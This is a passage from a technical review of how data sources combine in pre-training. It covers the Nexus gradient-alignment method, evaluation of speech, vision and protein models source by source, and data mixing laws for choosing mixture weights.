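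The result also applies only to a model used without further training. If a developer fine-tunes the example model on one source until it reaches that source's minimum, the loss falls to 0 with distant minima but only to 0.495 with close ones. Optimising for performance after fine-tuning could therefore lead to the distant minima.

### How Nexus changes the update

Finding every source's minimum during training would take far too much computation. Nexus, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, instead tries to make the sources' gradients point in similar directions, so that training on one source helps the others. In its original form, the algorithm repeats four steps:

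1. Make a copy of the model.
2. Choose a source at random, compute its gradient at the copy's current parameters, and move the copy a fixed distance γ against that gradient.
3. Repeat this until the copy has taken K steps, computing each gradient at the copy's new position.
4. Give the copy's total displacement to an ordinary optimiser such as AdamW, which treats it as a gradient and updates the real model.

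The order of the steps matters because each step changes the next gradient. With two sources, let h₁ and h₂ be their gradients, each divided by its own length. After a step on source 1, the gradient of source 2 is approximately

h₂(θ − γh₁) ≈ h₂(θ) − γJ₂h₁,

where the matrix J₂ describes how h₂ changes with the parameters. If source 2 comes first, the extra term is −γJ₁h₂. Averaged over both orders, these terms are approximately −γ/2 times the gradient of h₁·h₂, the cosine similarity of the two sources' gradients. Since the optimiser moves the model against the total, it lowers the losses and raises the similarity at the same time. A larger γ puts more emphasis on similarity. The approximation leaves out higher-order terms and an error that arises because J₁ and J₂ need not be symmetric.

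*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (Shi, Seely et al., 2021) had already proposed a nearly identical procedure for labelled data, called Fish. It also takes one step per source on a copy of the model and then moves the real model in the direction the copy moved, but it doesn't divide the gradients by their lengths. In a small example, one feature predicted the label with 93% accuracy in every source, while others worked better within one source but failed elsewhere. Ordinary training reached 97% accuracy on the training sources and 57% on a new one, while Fish reached 93% on both. The example also suggests a drawback, since Fish may neglect features that are useful for only one source.

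Cosine similarity between gradients is an imperfect proxy for how close the minima are. In the example with two parabolas, the gradients at θ = 0 point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1 whether the minima are distant or close. Their dot product also depends on their lengths, so it is −1 for the distant minima and −0.01 for the close ones. Chen and colleagues tried to maximise this product, but training then fell well behind AdamW. They explain that the optimiser can raise the product by making the gradients longer.

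Their second argument for similarity concerns the course of training rather than its end point. For very small gradient steps, the ratio

(g_task · g_train) / |g_train|²

is the amount by which the downstream loss falls for each unit of decrease in the pre-training loss. If the pre-training loss falls by 8 in total and this ratio is higher by only 0.004 throughout, the downstream loss ends up 0.032 lower. AdamW does not follow this idealised path, but the calculation shows how a slight difference in direction could add up.

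### Results with three billion parameters

The main experiment compares AdamW with and without Nexus by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens. The out-of-distribution loss is the loss on a separate in-house text collection.

| Measure | AdamW | Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training loss | 1.606 | 1.602 |
| Out-of-distribution loss | 1.302 | 1.290 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 44.0 | 59.0 |
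| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 32.0 | 40.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 43.0 | 47.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 47.8 | 48.9 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.8 | 29.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (a subset of GPQA) | 22.6 | 23.4 |
| Average accuracy | 37.1 | 40.3 |

The two mathematics benchmarks account for about nine-tenths of the gain in average accuracy. GPQA accuracy fell by 3.2 points, although the model's loss on GPQA also improved slightly. Nexus needs no additional gradient computations and lengthened this model's training by about 2.5%.

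Chen and colleagues also varied γ, the inner learning rate:

| Inner learning rate | Pre-training loss | Similarity within pre-training data | Similarity to out-of-distribution data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AdamW) | 1.606 | 0.450 | 0.223 | 37.1 |
| 0.01 | 1.598 | 0.454 | 0.225 | 38.2 |
| 0.04 | 1.600 | 0.542 | 0.288 | 39.5 |
| 0.10 | 1.602 | 0.547 | 0.304 | 40.2 |
| 0.40 | 1.622 | 0.566 | 0.351 | 37.7 |

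Similarity keeps rising up to a setting of 0.40, but accuracy drops there because the emphasis on similarity interferes with lowering the loss. Similarity is also a poor guide to accuracy at 0.01, where it hardly changes but accuracy rises by 1.1 points, about a third of the largest gain. The size of the increase in similarity is also uncertain, because a separate analysis of the main experiment found a similarity of only 0.466 within the pre-training data with Nexus.

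### Runs, benchmarks and training data

The 15-point gain on GSM8K was probably measured on only about 100 questions. The full test has 1,319, but the scores on the mathematics and programming benchmarks are almost all whole numbers, as they would be if each benchmark had 100 questions. Chance in the choice of questions is still an unlikely explanation for the gain, because both models answered the same questions and Nexus kept more than 95% of AdamW's correct answers, which reduces the standard error of the difference to about 4 points. If the two scores were independent and near 50%, they would differ by at least 15 points about once in thirty comparisons by chance. By contrast, the GPQA scores are all consistent with a test of 128 questions, on which the 3.2-point drop would be a difference of only four questions.

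Results can vary between training runs as well as with the choice of questions. Chen and colleagues ran each method three times on the model with 1 billion parameters and twice on the one with 3 billion. Average accuracy rose from 22.4 to 24.1 in the smaller model and from 37.4 to 40.3 in the larger one, with little variation between runs. This supports the average gain, but all runs used the same data order, and there are no repeated results for individual benchmarks.

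The GSM8K gain depends heavily on the learning-rate schedule. In the main experiment, the learning rate stays constant for most of training and falls only near the end. When it instead fell gradually, following a cosine curve, AdamW scored 60 on GSM8K and Nexus 59. Changing the schedule thus improved AdamW's score by about as much as the 15 points Nexus had gained over it in the main experiment. Nexus still had the higher average accuracy under the cosine schedule, at 43.4 against 41.0. But the change also lowered AdamW's pre-training loss from 1.606 to 1.526 and raised its average accuracy above what Nexus had achieved in the main experiment.

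Accuracy and loss also disagreed in a fine-tuning test. Before fine-tuning, the Nexus model had a lower average downstream loss than the AdamW model (1.552 against 1.583) but also a lower average accuracy (39.9 against 41.4). After fine-tuning, the Nexus model had the higher accuracy (42.7 against 40.7). Small benchmarks could explain this pattern, or fine-tuning could have brought out an advantage that was hard to see in the model's earlier answers.

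Both the main training corpus and the out-of-distribution text are in-house, so outsiders can't repeat the central experiment. Chen and colleagues also trained models on a public dataset. The 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 39.0 to 41.2, but most of the gain came from MBPP, which rose from 23 to 38. The average over the other seven benchmarks rose by only about 0.4 points. For the 1-billion-parameter model, MBPP rose from 1 to 15, and the average over the other seven fell slightly. In both models, GSM8K accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points while the loss on it got worse.

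Chen and colleagues prefer their own data because the public dataset contains training examples from the benchmarks. They suggest that this leak raises AdamW's scores and that Nexus is less prone to memorising the leaked examples. That could explain the smaller gain on GSM8K, but they didn't test this, for instance by retraining without those examples. The fall in out-of-distribution loss, from 1.623 to 1.606 in the larger model, is the more convincing result on public data.

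Most changes to training have little effect on downstream performance at a given pre-training loss. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that the relation between training loss and test loss depends mainly on the pre-training data, while model size and optimiser settings have little or no influence. Chen and colleagues saw the same when they compared AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser. Muon reached a lower pre-training loss and better downstream results, but at any given pre-training loss the two had almost the same downstream loss. Equal loss on the same data therefore usually means similar performance, and Nexus would be an exception, with a difference of about 0.02 to 0.03 in downstream loss.

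### Closeness or flatness

A model with distant minima can still do well on a new task if its loss rises slowly between its parameters and the task's minimum. For a parabola, the extra loss is

0.5 × curvature × distance²,

so lower curvature, or flatness, helps as much as closeness. The measurements suggest that Nexus changed curvature more than distance. To find the distances, Chen and colleagues continued training the 3-billion-parameter models on each task until they reached its minimum. The distance was only 0.2% shorter with Nexus for the out-of-distribution data, 2.7% shorter for GSM8K, and slightly longer for MBPP. In the 1-billion-parameter model, by contrast, the largest curvature of the loss after 50,000 training steps was 1.6 with Nexus and 8.3 with AdamW.

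Curvature in the steepest direction may not matter for a given task, so these figures don't prove that flatness caused the gains. Still, a 2.7% shorter distance reduces the squared distance by only about 5%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown how much closeness and flatness each contribute.

Other studies give independent evidence that flatness matters. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the model trained with the harmful objective had more than twice the total curvature of the normally trained one (19.3 against 8.0). They also proved that, under certain conditions, the randomness of ordinary training moves a model towards flatter regions after it reaches the minimal loss. This would explain why the model's features keep improving after its loss stops falling.

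Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the effect of flatness in models of 20 to 150 million parameters pre-trained on public web text. Their training method first moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, then uses the gradient at that point for the update. This favours flat regions, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss only slightly. They fine-tuned the resulting models on code, mathematics and other data and measured how much the original pre-training loss rose. Among models with 60 million parameters and the same pre-training loss, those trained for flatness showed a smaller rise at a given level of performance on the new data.

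Watts and colleagues also applied the method to a larger model, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, but only during a late stage of its training. Its general benchmark scores then dropped 31% less after fine-tuning on mathematics. These results are good evidence that equal loss can hide a difference in the parameters. However, they concern how well a model keeps its abilities during later training, and don't test whether its data sources have close minima.

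### Which sources gained

In the experiments, Nexus takes one step per mini-batch, the small set of examples used to compute a gradient. Taking one step per source would require unusually large batches because there are more than 50 sources. Chen and colleagues argue that consecutive mini-batches probably come from different sources because each source has a small weight.

That depends on the mixture. If every mini-batch comes from a single source and the weights are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, as in the earlier example, two consecutive mini-batches come from different sources only 18% of the time, and only 3.6% of pairs combine the largest source with the smallest. If each mini-batch contains text from many sources, every mini-batch gradient estimates the gradient of the same mixture, and aligning these estimates is not the same as aligning the gradients of different sources. Shi and colleagues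 similarly argue that steps on batches from one source help the model generalise within that source, while steps on batches from different sources help it generalise across them.

Sources did align somewhat, since the measured similarity within the pre-training data rose. To test whether sources with less data benefit, Chen and colleagues trained models on mixtures with 10%, 40% and 70% mathematics. As the share of mathematics rose, Nexus's advantage on GSM8K fell from 15 points to 6 and then −1, while its advantage on MMLU grew from 1.1 points to 3.4 and then 5.8. They conclude that Nexus automatically helps whatever is scarce in the mixture.

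The pattern fits that conclusion, but AdamW's GSM8K score also rose from 44 to 77 as the share of mathematics grew, which left less room for improvement. With 70% mathematics, Nexus had a slightly higher out-of-distribution loss than AdamW (1.409 against 1.399), but its average accuracy was 2.4 points higher.

None of these experiments reports the held-out loss or the quality of the representation for each training source. A score on a benchmark such as GSM8K may depend on several sources, and some sources may have no benchmark. All eight benchmarks are in English, so if the corpus contains other languages, a model could have become worse at those languages without a change in its average score.

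## Testing the representation of each source

Researchers can test what a model has learned about a source by probing the model's frozen features or fine-tuning it, using labelled data from that source and a task that depends on the source's content, such as transcribing speech in one language. They can also repeat either test with a second model pre-trained on that source alone to see whether the other sources in the mixture helped or hurt.

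### How the test affects the result

In *ML-SUPERB 2.0*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested two speech models with about 300 million parameters each. XLS-R was pre-trained on 128 languages and MMS on 1,406. The scores are character error rates (CER), the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the length of the correct transcript. The rate can exceed 100% because extra characters count as errors. The mean scores cover 122 languages.

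| Test | XLS-R, mean CER | MMS, mean CER | XLS-R, worst language | MMS, worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features, small probe | 24.8 | 24.7 | 75.1 | 67.6 |
| Frozen features, large probe | 18.2 | 20.4 | 69.5 | 61.5 |
| Frozen features, large probe with a decoder | 16.9 | 16.6 | 63.8 | 69.8 |
| Fine-tuning the middle layers | 18.5 | 15.5 | 73.2 | 62.7 |
| Fine-tuning all layers | 15.8 | 27.4 | 70.2 | 80.5 |

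With the small probe, the two models tie on the mean. The large probe in the second row uses the same frozen features, yet XLS-R's error rate drops by more than a quarter, so the features contained information that the small probe failed to extract. But a low error rate with the large probe is weaker evidence that the features are good, because this probe has about 92 million trainable parameters instead of 6 million and can itself learn more of the task from the labelled speech.

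Fine-tuning can hide a poor representation by repairing it. Compared with the small probe, fine-tuning the middle layers of MMS cut the average error by 37%, but cut the error on the worst language by only 7%. Fine-tuning can also make a good representation look poor. Fine-tuning all layers of MMS gave an average error of 27.4, worse than the small probe, but when Shi, Wang and colleagues added a decoder, the average was 15.9. Both runs started from the same pre-trained model, so the 27.4 reflects the fine-tuning more than the features.

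The amount of labelled data can change the ranking too. *ML-SUPERB* (Shi, Berrebbi et al., 2023), the first version of the benchmark, compared a model pre-trained on 53 languages with a smaller one pre-trained on English audiobooks. It probed both on nine languages separately. The multilingual model had a higher average error rate with ten minutes of labelled speech (49.5% against 44.2%), but a slightly lower one with an hour (34.9% against 35.9%).

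### Adding images from other sources

*When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (Cole, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports an early controlled comparison with single-source models in computer vision. The study used SimCLR, a contrastive method that makes two altered versions of every image, for example by cropping it differently. The network learns to match the two versions and distinguish them from versions of other images. The four datasets were ImageNet (mostly objects), Places365 (scenes), iNat21 (10,000 species of plants and animals) and GLC20 (aerial and satellite images). The researchers trained linear classifiers on the frozen features.

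Among models pre-trained on a million images from a single dataset, the best features for each dataset came from the model pre-trained on that dataset. On iNat21, accuracy was 49.3% with features from iNat21 and 37.3% with features from ImageNet, the next best.

They then shuffled datasets together. Every row below except the last two includes 250,000 images from the dataset being tested. The scores are accuracies in per cent.

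| Pre-training images | iNat21 | ImageNet | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 from the tested dataset | 45.1 | 60.8 | 48.5 |
| The same plus 250,000 from iNat21 | – | 59.7 | 48.3 |
| The same plus 250,000 from ImageNet | 44.4 | – | 49.0 |
| The same plus 250,000 from Places365 | 42.8 | 59.6 | – |
| The same plus 250,000 from each of the other three | 41.0 | 57.4 | 48.2 |
| 500,000 from the tested dataset | 47.7 | 62.9 | 49.9 |
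| 1,000,000 from the tested dataset | 49.3 | 64.4 | 50.1 |

Adding images from other datasets lowered accuracy in eight of nine cases, although the network still trained on the same 250,000 images from the tested dataset. With all four datasets in the pool, accuracy fell by 4.1 points on iNat21 but by only 0.3 points on Places365, a drop that could be due to chance.

Cole and colleagues suggest that a varied pool makes the contrastive task too easy, though they didn't test this explanation. Suppose the network has to find the matching version among 100 images and can recognise only which dataset an image comes from. If all 100 come from one dataset, it has to guess, and its loss is ln 100, or 4.61. If 25 come from each of four datasets, it can rule out 75 of them, and its loss falls to ln 25, or 3.22. The averaged loss is 1.39 lower, although the network has learned nothing about species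 or scenes. The speech model in *Omnilingual ASR* avoids this shortcut because its false candidates all come from the same recording as the true one.

A shortage of capacity could also explain the drop, but another experiment suggests that combining the datasets would have helped little even if they hadn't shared a network. Cole and colleagues trained one network on ImageNet and another on iNat21, then joined their features. Compared with features from only the network trained on the matching dataset, the joined features raised accuracy by 1.4 points on iNat21 and lowered it by 0.6 on ImageNet.

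The same study shows how an easy task can hide a weak representation. A classifier using self-supervised features from iNat21 identified an organism's kingdom about as well as a fully supervised network, but its accuracy on species was only about 50%, against 79.1% for the supervised network. Plentiful labels can also hide a weakness. Fine-tuning a pre-trained network clearly beat training from scratch with 10,000 or 50,000 labelled images, but the two did about equally well with many more labels, so the score no longer depended much on pre-training.

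Even with the same number of labels, the test can be harder for some sources than for others. With 50,000 labels, fine-tuned networks fell short of full supervision by about 11 points on Places365, 21 on ImageNet and 56 on iNat21. But 50,000 labels are 137 per class on Places365, 50 on ImageNet and only five on iNat21, so part of the 56-point gap comes from the test having so few labels per class.

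### Later image studies

Most of these experiments used one contrastive method, one architecture and at most about a million images. Later work supports the finding that pre-training data should resemble the task, but it doesn't support a general rule that mixing data does harm. *UDA-Bench (2024)* covers three families of self-supervised methods and finds that pre-training on pictures of objects helps most with object tasks, and pre-training on scenes helps most with scene tasks.

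Bundele, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging*, tested pooling datasets with several methods. Pooling three similar sets of CT images of organs raised average accuracy above that of models trained on each set alone. Combining CT images with chest X-rays and microscope images of colon tissue brought no significant gain and sometimes hurt performance. The pools were larger than the single datasets, so some of the benefit of pooling the CT sets may come from having more images of a similar kind.

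The ranking of the two pools reversed when models had to recognise images unlike their training data. The mixed pool helped more than single datasets did, while the pool of similar images usually made models worse at this. A hospital that wants a model to flag unfamiliar scans could therefore prefer the mixed pool, even though it did worse on classification.

Mixing can also help when two sources show similar things in different styles. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization (2024)* reports that adding renditions, such as drawings, to a fixed set of natural images slightly improved results on natural images too. The gain shrank quickly, and extra natural images helped much more. Cole and colleagues also found that data from the same source helped more, but most of their additions from other sources made results worse.

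Agrawal, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *CHAMMI-75*, assembled 2.8 million microscopy images from 74 studies for pre-training and attribute their model's gains mainly to this diversity. In their comparison of earlier models, the ranking depended on the task. A model pre-trained on 100,000 microscope images scored 79.1 at detecting the effects of altered genes in single cells, while DINOv2, pre-trained on 142 million ordinary images, scored 72.3. DINOv2 scored higher at locating proteins within cells, 53.8 to 44.1, so a biologist could not tell from either result alone which model represents cells better.

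A model can also score well on a benchmark because its developers chose the training data with that benchmark in mind. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training (2025)* criticises DINOv2 and its successor for this, because their developers searched for training images similar to those in benchmarks and also added benchmark training images directly, repeating some up to 100 times. *DINOv3 (2025)* compares its data mixture with raw data on five tests, two of which use ImageNet, one of the datasets the developers added. A high score on those two tests is little evidence of how well the model represents sources that have no benchmark.

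### From the average language to the worst

The first ML-SUPERB covered 143 languages. It kept each pre-trained model frozen, trained a small probe on ten minutes or an hour of speech per language and corpus, and tested on about ten more minutes. XLSR-128, called XLS-R above, did best at recognising many languages at once, with a mean CER of 22.0 with an hour of training speech per language and corpus. But multilingual pre-training did not always help. A model pre-trained on 14,000 hours of English, French and Spanish had a mean CER of 33.4, while one of the same size pre-trained on only 1,000 hours of English had 31.4.

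This does not show that separate models for each language would be better, because the monolingual model in this comparison was pre-trained on English and then evaluated on all the other languages too. A single-source baseline for Swahili would be a model pre-trained on Swahili, and the benchmark has no such model for most of its languages. The comparison of Dutch, English and multilingual speech models described earlier comes closer to testing this, because one of its models was pre-trained on Dutch alone.

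After the benchmark's first competition, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023, *Findings of the 2023 ML-SUPERB Challenge*) added 54 corpora, including conversations and singing, and kept them hidden from participants. With an hour of labelled speech, the largest MMS model had a mean character error rate of 18.1 on the public languages and 37.4 on the hidden ones, so its average on the public sources was a poor guide to its performance on the hidden ones.

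In the same results, the better model depended on the group of languages. Across the main public languages, XLSR-128 had a lower mean CER than the MMS model of the same size (22.0 against 24.0, with an hour of labelled speech). On 20 languages with only five labelled recordings each, MMS did better (36.5 against 39.3). MMS was trained on more than ten times as many languages, which may have helped where labels were scarce, but the two models' training data also differed in other ways.

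Version 2.0 added the standard deviation across languages and the error rate on the worst language, usually Lao or Min Nan Chinese. Sources can also differ greatly within one language. On Urdu, the best system had a CER of 21.8 on one corpus and 56.9 on another, and the average of about 39 is far from both. CTC-DRO, a method for training on the worst-served source, uses data from version 2.0.

*The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2025) scored each system by its mean character error rate (CER) on its 15 worst languages, instead of its CER on the single worst one. The general test set has 149 languages, and a separate one has 93 accents and dialects. The table gives four baselines and, in the last row, the best result any competition entry reached on each measure, so the results in that row may come from different entries.

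| System | Mean CER | Standard deviation | Mean CER, 15 worst languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| XEUS | 40.2 | 25.2 | 82.5 |
| XLSR-53 | 51.9 | 19.4 | 92.8 |
| OWSM | 43.0 | 50.0 | 122.8 |
| Whisper | 43.2 | 41.0 | 122.9 |
| Best result on each measure | 20.9 | 19.4 | 78.4 |

On average, Whisper and OWSM are only about three points behind XEUS, the strongest baseline overall, but on their worst languages they are 40 points behind. Both are supervised models that Chen, Meng and colleagues used without further training, and both did much worse on languages missing from their training data. Whisper's mean CER was 40.7 on the languages it was trained on and 76.2 on the others.

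A low standard deviation can also mislead, because a system with an error rate of 60% on every language would have a standard deviation of zero. XLSR-53 has the lowest standard deviation of the baselines because it does poorly on most languages.

The best entry beat XEUS by 19.3 points on mean CER (the paper's abstract gives 18), but the best improvement on the worst 15 was only 4.1 points. We can work out how unevenly the gains fell even though the two figures may belong to different entries. No entry did better than 78.4 on its 15 worst languages, so the one with a mean of 20.9 had at least 78.4 there. Its average over the other 134 languages can then be at most

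(149 × 20.9 − 15 × 78.4) / 134 ≈ 14.5.

For XEUS, the corresponding average is 35.5. The entry with the best mean therefore cut the error rate on most languages by more than half, but it remained close to unusable on its worst 15 languages.

The languages on which XEUS did worst may have improved by more than 4.1 points. The 15 worst languages are chosen separately for each system, so if a new system fixes one language, another replaces it in the average. Finding out how much a particular language changed, such as Lao, requires looking at its individual score.

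These gains also don't measure representations alone. Participants could use any training data and any method, including supervised models, whereas XEUS was a frozen model with a small probe. Much of the improvement could come from more labelled speech or better fine-tuning. Even with so few restrictions, nobody made much progress on the worst languages.

### Proteins from neglected branches of life

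The same questions apply to protein language models, which learn to predict the amino acids in a protein as text models predict words. Ding and Steinhardt (2024), in *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling*, found that these models systematically assign higher likelihoods to proteins from certain species, regardless of the protein. They trace the bias largely to how often each species appears in protein databases. Valence Labs' summary of the paper reports that, after controlling for protein type, species accounted for 26% to 69% of the variance in likelihood, depending on the model. Biologists use likelihood to select new designs, and Ding and Steinhardt show that the bias can hinder efforts to make proteins more heat-resistant.

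Likelihood is a measure of prediction, so it leaves open what the features contain. Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, examined both. In the database behind the models they tested, proteins from cellular organisms outnumber viral ones by about 119 to one. In one model with 600 million parameters, the median perplexity was 3.2 for cellular proteins and 15.3 for viral ones. (With 20 amino acids to choose from, guessing would give 20.)

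Unequal sampling may not be the whole explanation. The model could not have trained on cellular proteins published after its release, yet their median perplexity was 5.3, presumably because they resemble proteins it had seen. Viral proteins are rarer in the data, and they are also less like the rest because viruses evolve under different pressures.

Despite the high perplexity, a linear probe could distinguish viral proteins from cellular ones almost perfectly. In the largest version of the model, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of cellular proteins, the probe caught 96.7% of the viral ones, while a classifier that used only perplexity caught 39.2%. The features therefore contain information about viruses that the loss doesn't measure.

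Separating viral proteins from other proteins with a linear probe does not show that a model represents viral proteins well. The probe could separate them even in one of the models Bigot and colleagues tested that was trained without any viral proteins. A model's representations can distinguish a foreign protein without capturing what a mutation would do to it, and the paper cites benchmark results in which such models predict the effects of viral mutations poorly. Testing how well a model represents a source therefore requires a task about differences within that source.

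*Protein Language Models are Accidental Taxonomists* (Hallee, Peleg et al., 2025) describes a related problem in datasets for predicting whether two proteins interact. The two proteins in an interacting pair almost always come from the same species, while those in a randomly chosen negative pair almost always come from different species. Protein features reveal the species, so a classifier can score well by checking whether the species match. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the features contain information about interactions.

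Larger models helped some virus families far more than others, a difference that an average over all viral proteins hides. Bigot and colleagues counted a protein as well modelled if its perplexity was below 5. Between 300 million and 6 billion parameters, the share of human viral proteins below that threshold rose from about 5% to 17%. For papillomaviruses and retroviruses, it rose by roughly 60 percentage points, but most proteins of the influenza family stayed above the threshold. Retroviruses may have gained so much because they share several proteins with cellular organisms.

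Fine-tuning can partly correct a model's poor representation of a source. *Fine-tuning protein language models unlocks the potential of underrepresented viral proteomes* (Sawhney, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports better features for viral proteins after further training of three models, each with about 3 billion parameters, on some 314,000 viral proteins. This training changed only 4 to 9 million parameters in each model. But the main test set contains the same protein families as the training set, so the gain may be smaller for a newly discovered family.

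### What to report for a pre-trained model

A useful report starts with a table that gives one score per source, much as Paloma does for losses. If a language appears in several corpora, each corpus needs its own row, because a combined score would hide a case like Urdu. The developer should also state the probe, the amount of labelled data and whether any pre-trained parameters changed. Running at least two tests, such as a small probe and partial fine-tuning, shows whether a ranking depends on the choice of test.

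Raw scores are hard to compare across sources for the same reason that raw losses are. Suppose a shared model has an error rate of 30% on language A and 20% on language B, while models pre-trained on each language alone reach 28% and 10%. The shared model is then 10 points worse than the single-language model on B but only 2 points worse on A, even though its own error rate is lower on B.

A single-source baseline can match the pool either in data from that source or in total data, and Cole and colleagues' table contains both. On iNat21, a model pre-trained on the four-dataset pool scored 41.0, against 45.1 for one trained on only the pool's 250,000 iNat21 images and 49.3 for one trained on a million iNat21 images. The first comparison measures how adding the other sources affected the features. The second shows how much a developer could have gained by collecting more data from the source,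 which is often impossible. Training a baseline for each of 149 languages would be expensive, but a developer could do it for a few, including some from the bottom of the table.

The mean, the spread and the mean of the worst k sources summarise the table, with k fixed in advance. All three are needed because a model that is equally bad at every source can also have a low spread. The worst sources should be listed by name, partly so that readers can follow them from one model to the next and partly because some may score badly because of errors in the test. While preparing the 2025 challenge, Chen, Meng and colleagues found that one corpus wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet and another in Cyrillic. A system that recognised every word but wrote it in the other alphabet would be marked wrong on almost every character.

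Small test sets make the worst scores especially unreliable. Suppose a language's ten-minute test set has 75 recordings, whose error rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of that language's score is 20/√75, or about 2.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±4.5 points. The standard error of the mean over 149 such languages is only about 0.2 points, so the mean can be precise even when no individual score is.

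A language can score among the worst partly by chance. If all 149 languages had the same true error rate, the 15 that scored worst would still look about four points worse than the average. A developer can avoid this bias by choosing the worst 15 on the development set and reporting their scores on the test set. ML-SUPERB provides separate development and test sets for most of its languages.

One can estimate the remaining uncertainty by drawing recordings at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original test set, recomputing every summary, and repeating this many times. Sawhney and colleagues repeated their protein clustering test on 1,000 random samples of protein families. For speech, drawing whole speakers is safer than drawing single recordings, because a system that makes errors on one of a speaker's recordings will probably make errors on the others. If the ten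 minutes for a language come from only two speakers, resampling cannot show how well the model would do on a third.

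## Choosing how much each source counts in training

A developer who finds that a model represents one source poorly will usually start by raising that source's mixture weight. This requires no change to the model, but it reduces the share left for the other sources, so the developer has to decide how much to raise the weight. Temperature sampling sets the weights by a rule based on the size of each source. Newer methods predict how the losses change with the mixture and then search for the best mixture.

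The survey of mixing methods by Chen and colleagues describes this search as two nested problems. The inner problem is ordinary training on a given mixture, and the outer problem is to find the mixture whose trained model has the lowest loss on a validation set. A source's share of the training data can therefore differ from its share of the validation set. A source that is missing from the validation set affects the choice of mixture only through how training on it changes the loss on the sources that are included.

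### Predicting each source's loss

A simple formula can predict per-source losses for mixtures that nobody has trained on, as Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, found. They began with small models trained on five mixtures of GitHub code and web text. When they subtracted a constant from each source's loss, the logarithm of the remainder fell in a straight line as the source's share grew. For several sources, their law is

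Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼ hⱼ),

where hⱼ is the share of source j in the training data. The constant cᵢ is the loss on source i that no change of mixture can remove, kᵢ sets the size of the rest, and tᵢⱼ describes how source j affects the loss on source i. Ye and colleagues rejected a power law because it becomes infinite as a share approaches zero, while real losses stay finite.

Ye and colleagues interpret a negative tᵢⱼ as a sign that source j helps source i. However, the shares always add up to one, so adding 1 to every coefficient for source i and dividing kᵢ by e leaves all predictions unchanged. Only the differences between source i's coefficients are therefore meaningful. They also report that most pairs of sources are largely unrelated, but their near-zero coefficients show only that the other sources have almost interchangeable effects on source i, which may still benefit from all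 of them.

In a test with code, books and web text, they fitted the law to 24 mixtures and predicted the losses for eight others. The average error was 0.037 on code and about 0.008 on books and web text. The law did less well in Dai and Zheng's 17-source comparison, where its mean error was 6.99%, more than four times that of their formula.

Ye and colleagues chose a mixture for a model with a billion parameters by first training models with 70 to 410 million parameters on 20 mixtures. They extrapolated the loss for each mixture to longer training and then to the larger model, and fitted the law to the extrapolated losses. With the mixture they chose, the larger model reached the default mixture's final performance in 73% of the training steps. They measured performance by the loss on a whole validation set, which is also an average over sources.

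### A ceiling on one source

A law of this kind can also answer a different question: which mixture has the lowest average among those that keep every source below an acceptable loss? Take a large source A and a small source B with invented coefficients. Let h be the share of B in training, and let each loss depend only on the source's own share:

L_A = 2.0 + exp(−3(1 − h)) and L_B = 2.5 + 2 exp(−3h).

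Suppose A accounts for 90% of expected use, so the developer minimises 0.9 L_A + 0.1 L_B. Suppose also that the model is useless for B if its loss on B is above 3.0. Setting the derivative of the average to zero gives h = ½ + ln(2/9)/6, or about 0.249.

| Share of B in training | Loss on A | Loss on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 (its share of use) | 2.067 | 3.982 | 2.259 |
| 0.249 (lowest average) | 2.105 | 3.447 | 2.239 |
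| 0.462 (meets the ceiling) | 2.199 | 3.000 | 2.279 |

The mixture with the lowest average loss gives B a training share of h = 0.249, two and a half times its share of use, but B's loss is still 0.45 above the ceiling. To meet the ceiling, exp(−3h) must be at most 0.25, so h must be at least (ln 4)/3, or about 0.462. The average loss rises steadily as h increases beyond 0.249, so the best mixture that meets the ceiling has h = (ln 4)/3. Its average loss is 0.040 above the minimum.

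The developer could have reached the same mixture without a ceiling by giving B a weight of 0.285 instead of 0.10 in the average. Hardly anyone would know that weight in advance, but experience with earlier models may suggest a highest acceptable loss. Since the predictions have errors, it would be wise to leave a margin. If they are typically off by 0.04, the developer could aim for a loss of 2.96, which requires a share of about 0.49.

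Changing the weights can't satisfy every set of loss ceilings. If A also had a ceiling, at 2.15, B's share could be at most 0.368, which would be too little to meet B's ceiling. The developer would then need a larger model, more data or a different training method.

Ye and colleagues tested something close to a ceiling on a source's loss when they continued training a 70-million-parameter model on a mixture of its original data and Python code. Too much Python would have raised the loss on the original data. They used four trial mixtures to predict the share of Python that would leave that loss unchanged at the end of training, and a training run confirmed the prediction. However, they treated the original data as a single source although it combined many, so the loss on some part of it could still have risen.

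### What Olmix minimises and what it limits

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) developed the method in *Olmix* for Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They train at least 3(m + 1) proxy models on different mixtures of m sources. With 24 sources, that means 75 models, each with 30 million parameters and 3 billion training tokens. They test every proxy on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering, and record the bits per byte of the correct answers. For each task, they fit a formula of the same exponential form as the data mixing law. A solver then finds the mixture that minimizes the average predicted bits per byte plus a small penalty for moving away from the natural proportions. The penalty helps because the predictions are noisy.

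The solver also has to respect a limit on repetition,

hⱼ ≤ kNⱼ / R,

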